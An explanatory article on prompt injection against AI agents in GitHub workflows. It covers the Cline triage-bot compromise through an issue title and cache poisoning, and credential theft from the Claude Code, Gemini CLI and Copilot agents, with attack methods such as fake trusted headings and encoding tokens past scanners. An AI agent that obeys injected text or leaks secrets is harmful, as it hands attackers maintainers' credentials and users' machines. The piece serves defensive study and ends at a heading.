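# AI agents that review code, triage incidents and carry out engineering tasks: the security risks of delegated work

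## What engineering teams hand to agents, and why outside text endangers them

Software teams have long automated work that follows fixed rules, such as running tests or publishing a release. More recently, they have begun to give AI agents work that takes judgement. These agents are language models that can call tools, such as a shell, a file reader or a web service, and act on what the tools return. An agent may sort a project's incoming bug reports, review a proposed code change, look for the cause of an outage, or carry out a request from start to finish.

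The security risk arises because the agent reads text that strangers can write, in bug reports, code changes and system logs, and also holds credentials that those strangers lack. Someone who words a bug report so that the agent treats it as an order can have the agent use those credentials for them, without stealing a password. Most of the documented cases took place on GitHub, the largest code-hosting platform, where anyone with an account can submit bug reports and proposed changes to a public project.

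### Four jobs, and what people brought to them

An issue is a bug report or request that someone posts on a project's page. Triage means labelling new issues, spotting duplicates and deciding which are urgent, and a triage agent does this as the issues arrive. The people who look after a project, called maintainers, used to do this themselves, and they were somewhat suspicious of strangers. If an unknown user had asked them to paste an unexplained block of HTML into the documentation, most would have wanted to know what it was for. This habit isn't in any job description, so it is easy to leave out when software takes over the job.

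Code review starts from a pull request, a code change proposed for merging into the project. A review agent reads the change and comments on it, approves it or asks for changes. When people do this, the reviewer is normally somebody other than the author, so an attacker has to get past two people with different blind spots. Teams can lose this separation without deciding to drop it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. In the survey, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. That figure doesn't distinguish between review by the same model with the same context and review by a fresh one, which is an important difference. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues at Google, calls for strict isolation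 between the agent that writes code and the agent that reviews it or defines its tests.

Human review of agents' work often falls to one person too. Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of the Rochester Institute of Technology sorted 25,264 agent-written pull requests from May to July 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026). In 78.9% of them, a single developer did all the reviewing and fixing. Presumably, that developer had often also given the agent its task.

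An incident agent investigates a failure in a running service and proposes or applies a fix. It works from telemetry, which consists of the logs, metrics and traces that the system records about itself. Google's AI Operator is a detailed public example. When an alert fires, it runs several investigations in parallel, identifies a probable cause and chooses a fix from its available tools. An engineer must accept the fix for critical operations, but the agent applies it alone for minor incidents. It then waits to see whether the alert clears, and starts again if it does not.

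An engineer on call types a command, looks at the result and perhaps asks a colleague before typing the next one. This slowness protects the service by limiting how fast a mistake can spread. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that an agent's mistake can spread far faster and reach much further. One of their examples is "draining a cell", which takes part of the system out of the pool that receives traffic. This may carry little risk on a quiet day but be dangerous during a regional peak.

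A task agent takes an issue, ticket or request and carries it out from start to finish. When a person did this work, they were accountable for it, because colleagues knew whom to ask about a change and the author knew they would ask. An agent's pull request may have nobody in that position. The software-measurement company LinearB examined 2.7 million pull requests from 253 organisations and found that agents' changes waited more than five times as long for review as other changes. The lack of a clear owner is a central problem, according to the Finnish trade magazine ETN's report on the data, *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*. Google's answer is to give each agent its own identity, separate from any engineer's, so that the record shows which agent did what. The change may still have no person who answers for it.

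All four habits mattered in all four jobs. For instance, an incident agent also needs scepticism, because logs record strings that outsiders send to the service.

### How much of the work agents now do

A GitHub workflow is an automated job that starts when an event occurs, such as a new issue. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a packaged agent that a project can add to its workflows with a few lines of configuration. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub's public code in September 2026 and found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 to Google's Gemini CLI Action. These counts include workflows that rarely run and leave out private projects.

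Use is much heavier by other measures. By September 2026 agents were starting more than 40% of new pull requests on GitHub, some 110 million that month, up from 17% in March. These figures are from GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), as summarized in Japanese in @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*. Use of AI-assisted code review on the platform grew by over 90% in a year. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed professional developers between May and July 2026, and nine in ten said they used coding agents at work at least weekly, according to Gulf News' *90% of developers surveyed now use AI coding agents at work*.

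Sources disagree about whether agents' changes are merged more often than people's. In GitHub's September data, developers merged 90% of agent-started pull requests within two weeks, compared with 86% of the rest. LinearB found the reverse, with 79% of agents' changes merged within 30 days against 92% of people's, even in the best-performing organisations. The difference is probably due to the mix of projects. GitHub's totals include many new repositories, where the person who prompted the agent may be the only one who could object, while LinearB measured organisations where changes wait for colleagues to review them.

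In the surveys, people mostly use AI as an aid to code review, while a smaller group lets it work alone. Developers who answered the survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), all at one company, most often used AI to understand a pull request (79%). Between 39% and 46% used it to draft review comments that a person then checked, and between 13% and 23% let it comment autonomously. Teams are clearly under pressure to automate more. In the survey that Kerner reported, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 14% said their organisations had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. But *Level Up!* offers no evidence that AI review solves the problem of volume.

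Incident agents leave fewer public records because they run inside companies. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents at Google. Another Google system, which only suggests a likely cause to the on-call engineer, cut the average time to contain an incident by 10%.

### One run, step by step

In 2026, Microsoft's threat-intelligence team described a workflow that shows how a stranger's text can lead to an agent's action. The workflow belonged to a copy of a large open-source documentation project and used an agent to respond to new issues. The agent had three tools: one to search the repository (the project's store of files), one to read a file, and one to open a pull request with changes. Such a workflow runs as follows.

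1. A user opens an issue. GitHub starts the workflows whose files list that event and executes them on a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine.
2. The workflow builds a prompt. It combines the maintainers' instructions with the text of the issue, and the model receives the whole as one piece of text.
3. The model chooses a tool by writing out a request, for example to search for a certain heading. The program around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model writes its next request on that basis.
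4. Eventually the model asks for a change to the repository. That takes a permission which the person who opened the issue lacks. The tool succeeds anyway, because it acts with a token, a credential that lets a program use a service with a set of permissions.
5. The tool posts the result, here a pull request, on the project's page. A maintainer may merge it, or another automated job may.

In the case Microsoft found, the issue was disguised as a request for a diagnostic feature. Its text was a series of commands matched to the bot's tools: find this heading, read that file, append this block, open a pull request. The agent followed them, and the block contained an invisible image tag. If anyone had merged the change, the documentation site would have run the attacker's code in visitors' browsers and stolen the credentials that kept them logged in. Microsoft believes the attacker was using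 the copied project as a testing ground. The attacker could have proposed the same change directly, as any outsider can, but going through the agent made the project's own bot the listed author, which a busy maintainer might be readier to trust.

This can work even when the model has no tools. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) analyse a workflow from the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*. The first part of the workflow passes the title and body of a new issue to the model and asks for suitable labels. In the second part, a conventional script reads the model's answer and applies the labels. An outsider can write an issue that influences the model's answer, and through it the script, even though the script never reads the issue's text. The damage is small when the script only applies labels,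 but the same design becomes a serious risk when the script does something more consequential with the answer.

How much an attacker can gain depends on which credentials the runner holds. GitHub gives each run a token for the repository. Maintainers can add secrets, which are credentials stored for a workflow and meant to stay hidden from outsiders, such as keys to cloud accounts, tokens for publishing software packages, and keys for other companies' services. An agent workflow usually needs at least one secret, the key to the account that pays for the model. On a public project the workflow file is also public, so an attacker can study the prompt and the list of tools before writing anything.

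### What the two pull-request triggers expose

Outsiders cannot write to a project's repository. To propose a change they make a fork, a copy of the repository under their own account, edit the copy and open a pull request from it. GitHub has two events that can start a workflow at that moment, `pull_request` and `pull_request_target`, and the difference between them decides what an outsider's change can reach. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*, a guide for maintainers, sets out the rules:

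| | `pull_request` from a fork | `pull_request_target` |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow file that runs | The version in the proposed change | The version on the project's default branch |
| Code on the runner by default | The proposed change | The default branch |
| Repository token | Can only read | Can also write |
| Other secrets | No access | Access |

Under `pull_request`, an outsider can rewrite the workflow file itself, so GitHub gives the run almost nothing worth stealing. GitHub (2021) explained that these limits made it very difficult for a workflow to do routine tasks such as labelling an outsider's pull request or commenting on it. GitHub added `pull_request_target` to make those tasks possible. A run under `pull_request_target` can safely have a stronger token and secrets because it executes only code that the project already trusts.

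This protection ends when a maintainer overrides the default. Suppose a team wants to test outsiders' changes, and the tests need a secret. The team sets the workflow to run on `pull_request_target`, fetch the outsider's version of the code, and run the usual test command. The outsider wrote the files that define what that command does, so the outsider's commands run with the project's secrets. Security people call this a "pwn request", and it has caused several supply-chain compromises, in which attackers reach a program's users by tampering with the program at its source.

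In June, GitHub (2026) released a version of its standard step for fetching code that blocks the common forms of the mistake. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announced that the platform would block the event in all public repositories from that date unless a policy explicitly allows it. Private repositories keep the old behaviour.

A review agent needs a key to use its model, but GitHub withholds secrets from `pull_request` runs that come from forks. A project that wants automatic review of outsiders' changes therefore has a reason to choose the more dangerous event. Isbarov and colleagues call it the natural configuration for such projects, and they had to switch Google's sample workflow to it before their tests could give the agent its key.

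More fundamentally, the rule for using `pull_request_target` safely does not suit agents. It allows a workflow to inspect an outsider's code as data but never to execute it. That distinction is clear for a conventional script, but even when an agent only inspects a proposed change, what it reads can alter what it does next. Isbarov and colleagues argue that this weakens the protection even under plain `pull_request`, because the agent already has whatever privileges the run has, and ordinary sentences can steer it.

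The restrictions on forks do not cover triage agents, because issues do not come from forks. The Codex labelling workflow, for example, ran with a model key on issues from any user, and blocking `pull_request_target` would not have prevented this.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing text in an agent's input so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the term in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on databases. A website might take a name from a form and insert it into a database command written in SQL. If the "name" contains SQL, the database may execute it. Programmers solved the problem with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the value separate so that the database cannot run the value as a command.

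In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that comparing the two misleads people into expecting a similar fix. A database distinguishes commands from values, but a language model receives a single sequence of tokens (fragments of text) and predicts the next one from those before it. The maintainers' instructions and the stranger's issue are both in that sequence, and nothing in the mechanism marks one as binding and the other as material to work on. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, makes the same point and adds that these models are useful because they can follow instructions found in text.

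Developers can make attacks through outside text less likely to succeed by training models to give the operator's instructions priority, marking outside text as data, or scanning it for suspicious phrases. In David C's view, these measures cannot stop every attack because the underlying technology does not distinguish instructions from data, and a list of forbidden phrases is especially weak because an attacker can always reword. Isbarov and colleagues describe the leading models as increasingly resistant to orders hidden in a pull request's description, but their experiments found that attacks succeeded more easily through instruction files, the project files that an agent loads as guidance from its operator. On a public project, attackers can also try again with new wording as often as they like.

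Willison also distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which users get a model to produce something its maker forbids. A team that confuses the two may dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model maker rather than a risk to itself. In prompt injection, the attacker is a third party, and the victim is usually whoever deployed the agent or relied on it.

### The confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

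Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. The documentation bot was one, because it could write to the repository and wrote what the person who filed the issue wanted, though that person had no write access. Engineers can usually fix a confused deputy by making the program check whose authority it is acting on. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", because it has no dependable way to make that check, and concludes that designers should limit what a confused agent could do.

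David C passes on a rule of thumb, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that an agent's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. The rule is simple, but following it means giving up a lot. A stranger on GitHub can open an issue and comment on it but can't label it, so a triage agent that followed the rule strictly couldn't label the stranger's issue and therefore couldn't triage it.

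In June 2025, Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of capabilities that together make the danger acute: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, fetch the data and send it out. An agent workflow on a public repository can easily have all three. The runner holds the token and secrets, the issue or pull request is untrusted content, and the agent's job includes posting public comments, which the attacker can read.

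The trifecta is a test of whether an agent can be used to steal data, but some attacks do harm without stealing any. The documentation bot needed only permission to propose a change to do harm, not access to private data. The Agents Rule of Two, which Microsoft recommends for such workflows, therefore counts the ability to change things alongside the ability to communicate.

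## A triage bot that opened a path to software releases: Cline, 2025 to 2026

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool that developers use inside editors such as VS Code or from the command line. On 17 February 2026, someone outside the project used one of the project's tokens to publish an unauthorised version of the command-line program. The attack probably began three weeks earlier, when Cline's triage agent read the title of a new issue, took it for an instruction and ran a stranger's code. The agent's workflow did not hold the publishing tokens, but it shared a store of files with a workflow that did.

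### What the triage agent could do

Cline's maintainers added the agent on 21 December 2025 to give new issues a first response. It ran the model Claude Opus 4.5 through Anthropic's Claude Code Action. The security researcher Adnan Khan reproduced the agent's settings in *Clinejection* (2026). One setting let anyone with a GitHub account start the workflow by opening an issue. Another let the agent read, write and edit files, use the web, and run any shell command.

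A triage agent needs to read issues and post labels or comments, and the maintainers may have included the shell so that it could do this with GitHub's command-line program. But the unrestricted shell also let the agent download and run other people's software, which triage did not require. Khan advised allowing only file reading and the GitHub commands needed for triage.

The maintainers had been more careful with the workflow's permissions. According to *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident (Saoud Rizwan, 2026), the workflow's repository token could read the code and write to issues but could not change the code. The only other secret the workflow could reach directly was the key to Cline's Anthropic account. Someone who checked these permissions one by one might reasonably have concluded that the worst outcome was a stolen Anthropic key and some unwanted comments.

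### From an issue title to a stranger's code

The workflow copied the title of each new issue into the agent's prompt. Khan wrote a title that looked like an error message from a tool, followed by a request to install a helper package before continuing with the triage. This probably worked well because it resembled an ordinary obstacle, as agents often have to install a missing tool before they can continue a task.

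The package also seemed to come from Cline. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that when someone saves a change in a fork of a repository, GitHub also makes that change reachable through the original project's address. An outsider could therefore put a malicious package in a fork and give the agent an address with Cline's name in it.

The agent installed the package with npm, the standard installer and public registry for JavaScript packages. An npm package can include a script that runs automatically during installation, so the attacker's code had already run by the time the agent saw any result. Khan tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 on a copy of Cline's repository, using issues dated 2 January 2026. The agent installed the package in every attempt. Khan doesn't say how many attempts there were, so the test doesn't establish a success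 rate, but even a low rate could be enough for an attacker who can open issues freely.

### How a cache connected two workflows

At this point an attacker would control the triage runner, which held little worth stealing. The publishing tokens belonged to the workflows that released a test version of Cline every night, and Khan found a route to them through the build cache.

Many workflows start by installing the same third-party packages. To save time, a workflow can store the installed files in a cache for later runs to restore. Each cache entry has a key. In Cline's nightly workflow, the key included a fingerprint of the file that lists the required packages, so a run restored an entry only if the list hadn't changed. But the fingerprint didn't depend on the stored files, so anyone could calculate the key from the public repository and store different files under it. Planting such an entry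 for another workflow to restore is called cache poisoning.

GitHub separates caches by branch, and workflows that run on the default branch share one. The nightly release and the triage agent both ran there, the agent because an issue doesn't belong to any other branch. Willison (2026) writes in *6th March 2026* that the two workflows used the same cache key. Khan and Rizwan describe a broader weakness, in which code on the triage runner could write to the cache under any key, even if the triage workflow never used caching. If they are right, turning off caching in that workflow would not have helped.

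One obstacle remained. Nobody can overwrite an existing cache entry, and the triage token lacked permission to delete one. Khan's method gets GitHub to do the deleting:

1. Code on the triage runner fills the cache with more than 10 GB of junk, which exceeds the repository's free allowance.
2. GitHub deletes the entries that have gone unused longest, including the genuine packages.
3. The code stores a tampered entry under the key that the nightly workflow will request.
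4. At about 2 am UTC the nightly workflow restores that entry, and the attacker's code runs on a machine that holds the publishing tokens.

The second step used to be slow. GitHub's *New date for enforcement of cache eviction policy* (2025) announces a move from removing excess entries every 24 hours to checking for them hourly. According to Khan, GitHub then made removal immediate on 20 November 2025, so an attacker could complete the first three steps within minutes in a single run. Cline added its triage agent a month later.

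Khan (2024) had already shown the underlying problem without any AI involved, in *The Monsters in Your Build Cache*. Workflows that ran outsiders' code with a read-only token and no secrets looked safe, but an attacker could use the cache to move from them into other workflows. GitHub's *CodeQL documentation* also tells maintainers never to run untrusted code in the context of the default branch. A maintainer could know this rule and still not realize that it applies to a bot that answers issues. Rizwan now makes that connection, writing that giving an agent a shell and untrusted input is equivalent to giving every GitHub user a shell.

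### Why the nightly tokens were enough

Cline handled its stable releases more strictly than its nightly ones. The stable release workflow did not restore files from the cache, and Cline told Khan that a maintainer had to approve production releases. But the nightly tokens could also publish stable versions, so anyone who held them could bypass both precautions.

This followed from the way the registries assign permissions. The VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX, the two stores that carry Cline's VS Code extension, tie a token to a publisher, and Cline used the same publisher for its nightly and stable extensions. npm can tie a token to a single package, but Cline used the same package for nightly and stable versions of its command-line program. Khan recommended a separate package name and publisher for nightly builds, so that an attacker with stolen nightly tokens could reach only people who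 had chosen to test unfinished software.

The npm token was also long-lived and worked from any computer until somebody revoked it. npm offers an alternative called trusted publishing, in which a project names the workflow that may release its package, and that workflow obtains a short-lived credential when it runs. An attacker who copies this credential has little time to use it. npm also attaches a signed record that links the new version to the code and the workflow run that produced it. Trusted publishing would not have made the poisoned cache harmless, though, because code running inside the approved workflow could presumably still have tampered with whatever that workflow was about to publish.

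Cline had already adopted trusted publishing. Henrik Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, found the signed record on a nightly version but not on the unauthorised release. As far as Plate could tell from npm's data, the maintainers had set up trusted publishing without disabling the old token-based method, although npm's documentation strongly recommends restricting it. As long as the old token worked, a thief could use it to publish without going through trusted publishing.

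### A test that somebody copied

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. Khan wrote again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, including once to Cline's chief executive, but got no useful reply. Khan published the findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes.

The unauthorised release came eight days after Khan's article. The triage workflow no longer existed by then, so anyone who had used it to get the token must have done so earlier, although Snyk's account describes an unknown actor exploiting the same flaw on the eighth day. The timing made it natural to suspect that someone had used the article.

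*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) presents evidence of this from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity. On 28 January, twelve days before the disclosure, an account called "glthub-actions", spelled with a lowercase L in place of the first i, forked Cline's repository. Twelve minutes later the account opened an issue on the real project with a title that closely followed Khan's test. Within about five minutes it had closed the issue and changed the title to "user error".

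The attacker probably got the method from Khan's test copy of the repository, which was public, so anyone could read the test issues in it. Khan confirmed this to Bargury. In a later statement, quoted in Briefly's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw*, Khan said that "a different actor" had found the test and used it against Cline. Khan also denied running overt tests on Cline's own repository. Testing on a copy avoided any risk to Cline's releases, but leaving the copy public exposed the method while Cline was still ignoring the reports.

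The evidence for what happened next is good but incomplete. Cline's nightly workflows failed in an unusual way between 31 January and 3 February, when GitHub's standard step for fetching code ended with an error and no output. Khan recognised this as a sign of Cacheract, Khan's own publicly available tool for demonstrating cache poisoning, which takes over the clean-up part of that step. The timing fits an attack that began on 28 January. The issue contained instructions for the agent to fetch a script, but the attacker deleted that script and Bargury could not recover it. No public record shows the token leaving Cline's runner.

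The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) presents the full cache route as what happened, but SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker took the token. Rizwan describes the route only as something an attacker could do, but credits Khan with identifying signs of compromise in the nightly workflows. The cache route is by far the most likely explanation because it accounts for the copied issue, the odd failures and the theft of a token that the triage job never held.

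Bargury concludes that the attacker was probably a bug hunter giving a demonstration. A day earlier, the same account had attacked a test repository belonging to the software company New Relic, which Bargury says was set up to invite such attempts. A demonstration would explain the mild payload in Cline's case. The evidence about who published the release is weaker, because nothing public directly ties the account to it, and publishing to thousands of real users goes well beyond an ordinary demonstration.

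### The token that Cline failed to revoke

After Khan's disclosure, Cline began to replace its publishing tokens. On 10 February Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working credentials for npm and Open VSX. Khan forwarded the information to Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced every publishing token and that the old ones no longer worked.

This was wrong for npm, because someone at Cline had deleted the wrong token on 9 February and left the exposed one active. The team then checked npm's page for the organisation's tokens, which showed none active, but the exposed token did not appear there. Trying the exposed token would have revealed the mistake at once, but the team relied on the page, even after a warning that named npm.

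Rizwan says Cline did replace the tokens for the VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX properly on 9 February. This seems to conflict with the emailer's claim about Open VSX, unless the emailer hadn't checked recently. Cline later compared every release since 21 December with its code and workflow records and found no other unauthorised version on npm or in any extension store.

### What version 2.3.0 did, and the dispute over its severity

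The attacker published cline@2.3.0 at 3:26 am Pacific time on 17 February. It was identical to the previous version except for an added script that installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that runs on a user's computer and can execute commands and read files there.

StepSecurity, a company that monitors npm releases, flagged the new version 14 minutes later. Sai Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, explains that the version came from an ordinary npm account instead of Cline's release workflow and lacked the usual signed record. The alert didn't stop people from installing it. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 am and marked 2.3.0 as unsafe seven minutes later. By then, 2.3.0 had been available for about eight hours and downloaded roughly 4,000 times. Plate counted 418,545 downloads of the package over the preceding month, so 4,000 is about normal for eight hours.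 Some of these downloads may have come from automated systems, so the number of people affected is uncertain.

The official advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the severity as low. Plate agrees and compares the release to a prank, because OpenClaw is legitimate software and Plate found that installing it did not start the background service it operates through. Likhith considers OpenClaw a dangerous payload that could give an attacker a lasting foothold, with access to passwords and keys, but this argument assumes that the background service was running. Likhith also cites a serious flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29, which should not have applied because the script requested the latest version in mid-February.

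Bargury objects to the low rating for a different reason, calling the breach "as high as it gets". An attacker with Cline's publishing credentials could have put any code in the release, and every machine that installed it would have run that code. If they had also used the tokens for the extension stores, they could have reached far more people, since Cline reported five million installs and many editors update extensions automatically. Snyk, which discloses a security partnership with Cline, distinguishes the limited actual harm from this much larger possible harm.

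The low rating is defensible for users assessing their risk from version 2.3.0, but it would be a poor guide for a team deciding how urgently to fix a similar workflow. The harm stayed small only because of the payload the attacker chose, and Cline's defences did not limit that choice.

### If a person had done the triage

Most of the weaknesses did not depend on AI. If a person had sorted the issues, the nightly workflow would still have relied on a shared cache, its tokens could still have been used to publish stable versions, and Cline could still have ignored Khan's reports and deleted the wrong token. Attackers have also reached release systems in other ways. Snyk compares Cline with Ultralytics, an AI software project that attackers compromised in December 2024 through a misconfigured `pull_request_target` workflow. Hive Security describes attackers using pull requests to poison a cache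 at TanStack, a maker of JavaScript libraries, in May 2026.

Strangers could not use an issue to run code on Cline's default branch until the maintainers connected issues to an agent with a shell. A human triager might also have followed the request to install a helper, though an odd error message in an issue title would have made many suspicious. Those who followed it would probably have run the package on their own computer. That could also have been serious, especially if the computer held publishing credentials, but it would not have given the attacker this route through the shared cache.

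The agent also started work as soon as the issue appeared, so the attacker needed the malicious title to be visible for only about five minutes, at 3:51 am UTC. A person who came to the issue later would have seen a closed report labelled as a user's mistake.

Conventional automation can also turn a stranger's text into a command. In the attack on New Relic, the attacker hid a command in a branch name, and a workflow inserted that name into a shell command without checking it. As with SQL injection, programmers can fix this by keeping the name separate from the command. Cline's agent had no such fix, but by withholding shell access, the maintainers could still have limited what it could do after reading an issue.

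### Repairs at Cline and GitHub

Cline removed its AI triage workflows. Rizwan says any future version will have read-only access and no shell. Cline stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials, so an attacker who finds another way into a weak workflow can no longer use a cache to reach those credentials. All npm releases now go through trusted publishing, and the project keeps no long-lived npm tokens. When staff replace a credential, they must now test that the old one has stopped working. Cline also began setting up a formal process for answering vulnerability reports and hired outside firms to audit its build systems.

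Rizwan's list omits the separate nightly package and publisher that Khan recommended. The omission matters less for npm now that there is no token to steal. Rizwan describes no comparable replacement for the extension stores' tokens, although Cline said it was looking for safer alternatives to all its automation credentials.

GitHub later restricted, for all users, which events can write to the default branch's cache. Its *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), published in June, lists the few that still can, such as scheduled runs and changes pushed to the repository. New issues are not among them. A triage agent like Cline's could still run a stranger's code, but that code could no longer plant files in the cache for the nightly release to restore.

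## Review agents that gave away their own credentials: Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot

The attacker who targeted Cline had to run code on one machine and probably planted files for another. Attacks can often be simpler, because an agent that can post on a project's page can also post its own credentials there. In 2025 and 2026, several groups of researchers got agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub to do this.

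These credentials usually reach the agent as environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. One might hold the key to the model and another the repository token. Any program the agent starts also gets a copy unless someone prevents it. In most of the attacks, the attackers got the agent to read these values and publish them.

### Gemini CLI's triage agent

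Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, published by the security company Aikido in December 2025, describes an early case. Google ran a triage agent on the repository of Gemini CLI, its coding agent. The workflow put the title and body of each new issue into the agent's prompt. The agent held a repository token with write access, a key for the Gemini model and an access token for Google Cloud. It could use only a few commands, to print text and to view, edit or comment on an issue.

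Aikido's test issue reported a broken login button, followed by text formatted as an addition to GEMINI.md, the project's instruction file. This text told the agent to replace the contents of the issue with the model key and the repository token, and the agent did. Aikido ran the test on a private copy with test credentials, but on the real project anyone could have read the key and token. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report.

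As a precaution, Google's workflow passed along the issue's text in a way that kept a shell from executing it. This would have stopped the branch-name attack on New Relic, but the model still read the text. Limiting the model to a short list of commands did not help either, because editing an issue is a normal part of triage and also a way to publish something.

Daelman reports that the same pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies, though Aikido had confirmed a working attack for only some of the workflows it found. Anthropic's and OpenAI's packaged agents had safer defaults, since both refuse to run for people without write access unless a maintainer changes a setting. Changing that setting, `allowed_non_write_users`, was enough to expose Claude Code, whereas a maintainer using Codex would also have to turn off a second protection that limits the agent's rights on the runner.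 Once a Claude Code workflow accepted everyone, Aikido could almost always extract a privileged repository token, even if Claude fetched the issue itself instead of receiving it in the prompt.

### Three products that leaked through GitHub

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published attacks on three products, having developed two of the attacks with researchers at Johns Hopkins University. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) names the method after "command and control", the server through which attackers usually direct the machines they have broken into. These attacks need no such server because the instructions arrive in an issue or pull request and the credentials come back the same way.

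| Product | What the outsider wrote | Credentials exposed | How they left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | The title of a pull request | Anthropic key, repository token | The agent's review comment and the workflow's log |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | The title of an issue and comments on it | Gemini key | A public comment on the issue |
| Copilot's coding agent (GitHub) | Invisible text in an issue | Four, including a repository token and a personal access token | A file in a pull request |

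Of the three products, only Anthropic's is strictly a review agent. It checks pull requests for security flaws. The action copied the pull request's title into Claude's prompt and didn't restrict Claude's tools. Guan wrote a title instructing Claude to run some commands, and Claude posted their output as a "security finding".

Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, reports that Guan's first demonstration, in October 2025, ran only a harmless command. Anthropic asked whether the method could also steal credentials, and Guan showed that it could. An attacker could then give the pull request an unremarkable title, close it and delete the bot's comment. An attacker could also send the credentials to the workflow's log, where they were less likely to be noticed because few people read it.

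Guan acknowledges that a stranger could use this attack only where the maintainers had given pull requests from forks access to secrets, for example by choosing `pull_request_target`. The Gemini attack did not have this restriction because it started from an issue.

Copilot's coding agent is a task agent that starts when somebody assigns it an issue. Guan put the instructions in an HTML comment, which GitHub hides on the displayed page but keeps in the text the agent reads. A person did approve the job in this case, but the maintainer who assigned the issue would have seen only a short request for debugging.

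### Why the layers of defence did not hold

*Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same group, examines how an attack got through the several defences in Google's action. It describes a prompt that puts the outsider's text under a separate heading, with a warning that the text is untrusted. This helps only if the model keeps track of where the untrusted part ends, and the model receives the prompt's headings and any the outsider writes as the same kind of text. In the attack that Guan published, the outsider's text included a heading that announced a section of trusted content where sharing keys was allowed. Fendley, Liu and colleagues also scanned public workflows for similar flaws.

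The next defence is the model's training to refuse requests to reveal credentials, but this works only if the model recognises such a request. The attack in the paper used a report of an authentication error, followed by diagnostic steps that supposedly came from the project's own security procedure and ended with posting the results for the maintainers. The text contained no request for a secret, and a developer investigating a real authentication error might take much the same steps.

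A list of permitted commands doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but it can still expose credentials. Google's action allowed seemingly harmless commands that display or search files. Linux presents information about running programs as files, including their environment variables, so these commands can display a key stored in one of those variables. Forbidding particular commands is weaker still. Anthropic responded to Guan's report by blocking the command that lists running programs, but Guan pointed out that an agent could get the same information by reading the files Linux provides about them.

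Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes how Google's action failed to enforce its list of permitted tools. This flaw and a leaked credentials file let Pillar's researchers start from a public issue and gain Editor access to a Google Cloud project. Editor access normally allows someone to change most of what a project contains.

Google and GitHub had both removed sensitive values from the environment of the commands that their agents run, so a command that inspected its own environment would not have found them. But the main agent program still had its credentials, because it needs a key to call the model. A command could inspect the program that had started it and read them there. For Copilot, Guan found all four credentials in a helper program that supplies the agent with tools.

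Copilot had two more defences. GitHub scanned the agent's changes for secrets before they left the runner. The scanner recognised tokens by their usual opening characters, so Guan had the agent encode them first. This kind of scanner is useful when someone accidentally commits a key in its ordinary form, but much weaker when an attacker can tell the agent how to write the key. A firewall also blocked connections to unapproved sites, but it had to allow GitHub because the agent's job is to send code there, and the credentials went out with the code.

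Fendley and colleagues also measured how much each layer slows an attacker down. They built a program that uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write an attack, then checks how far the attack gets and revises it. In tests on Google's action running Gemini 2.5 Pro, reported in May 2026, the program needed 1.3 attempts on average to get the model to make a harmful tool call. It took 6 attempts to get past the restrictions in the code as well. Two older methods of writing attacks never completed a theft from this action within ten attempts, although both got two smaller Gemini models to make harmful calls.

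These averages come from only three trials per model, but the difference makes sense. To get past a restriction in code, an attacker has to know which commands work and where the credentials are, as well as how to persuade the model. Attackers can find this out on a public project, and six attempts is not many. Fendley and colleagues also extracted credentials from a test copy of a workflow that ran a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with both a prompt warning and restrictions in code.

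### A permission check that trusted every bot

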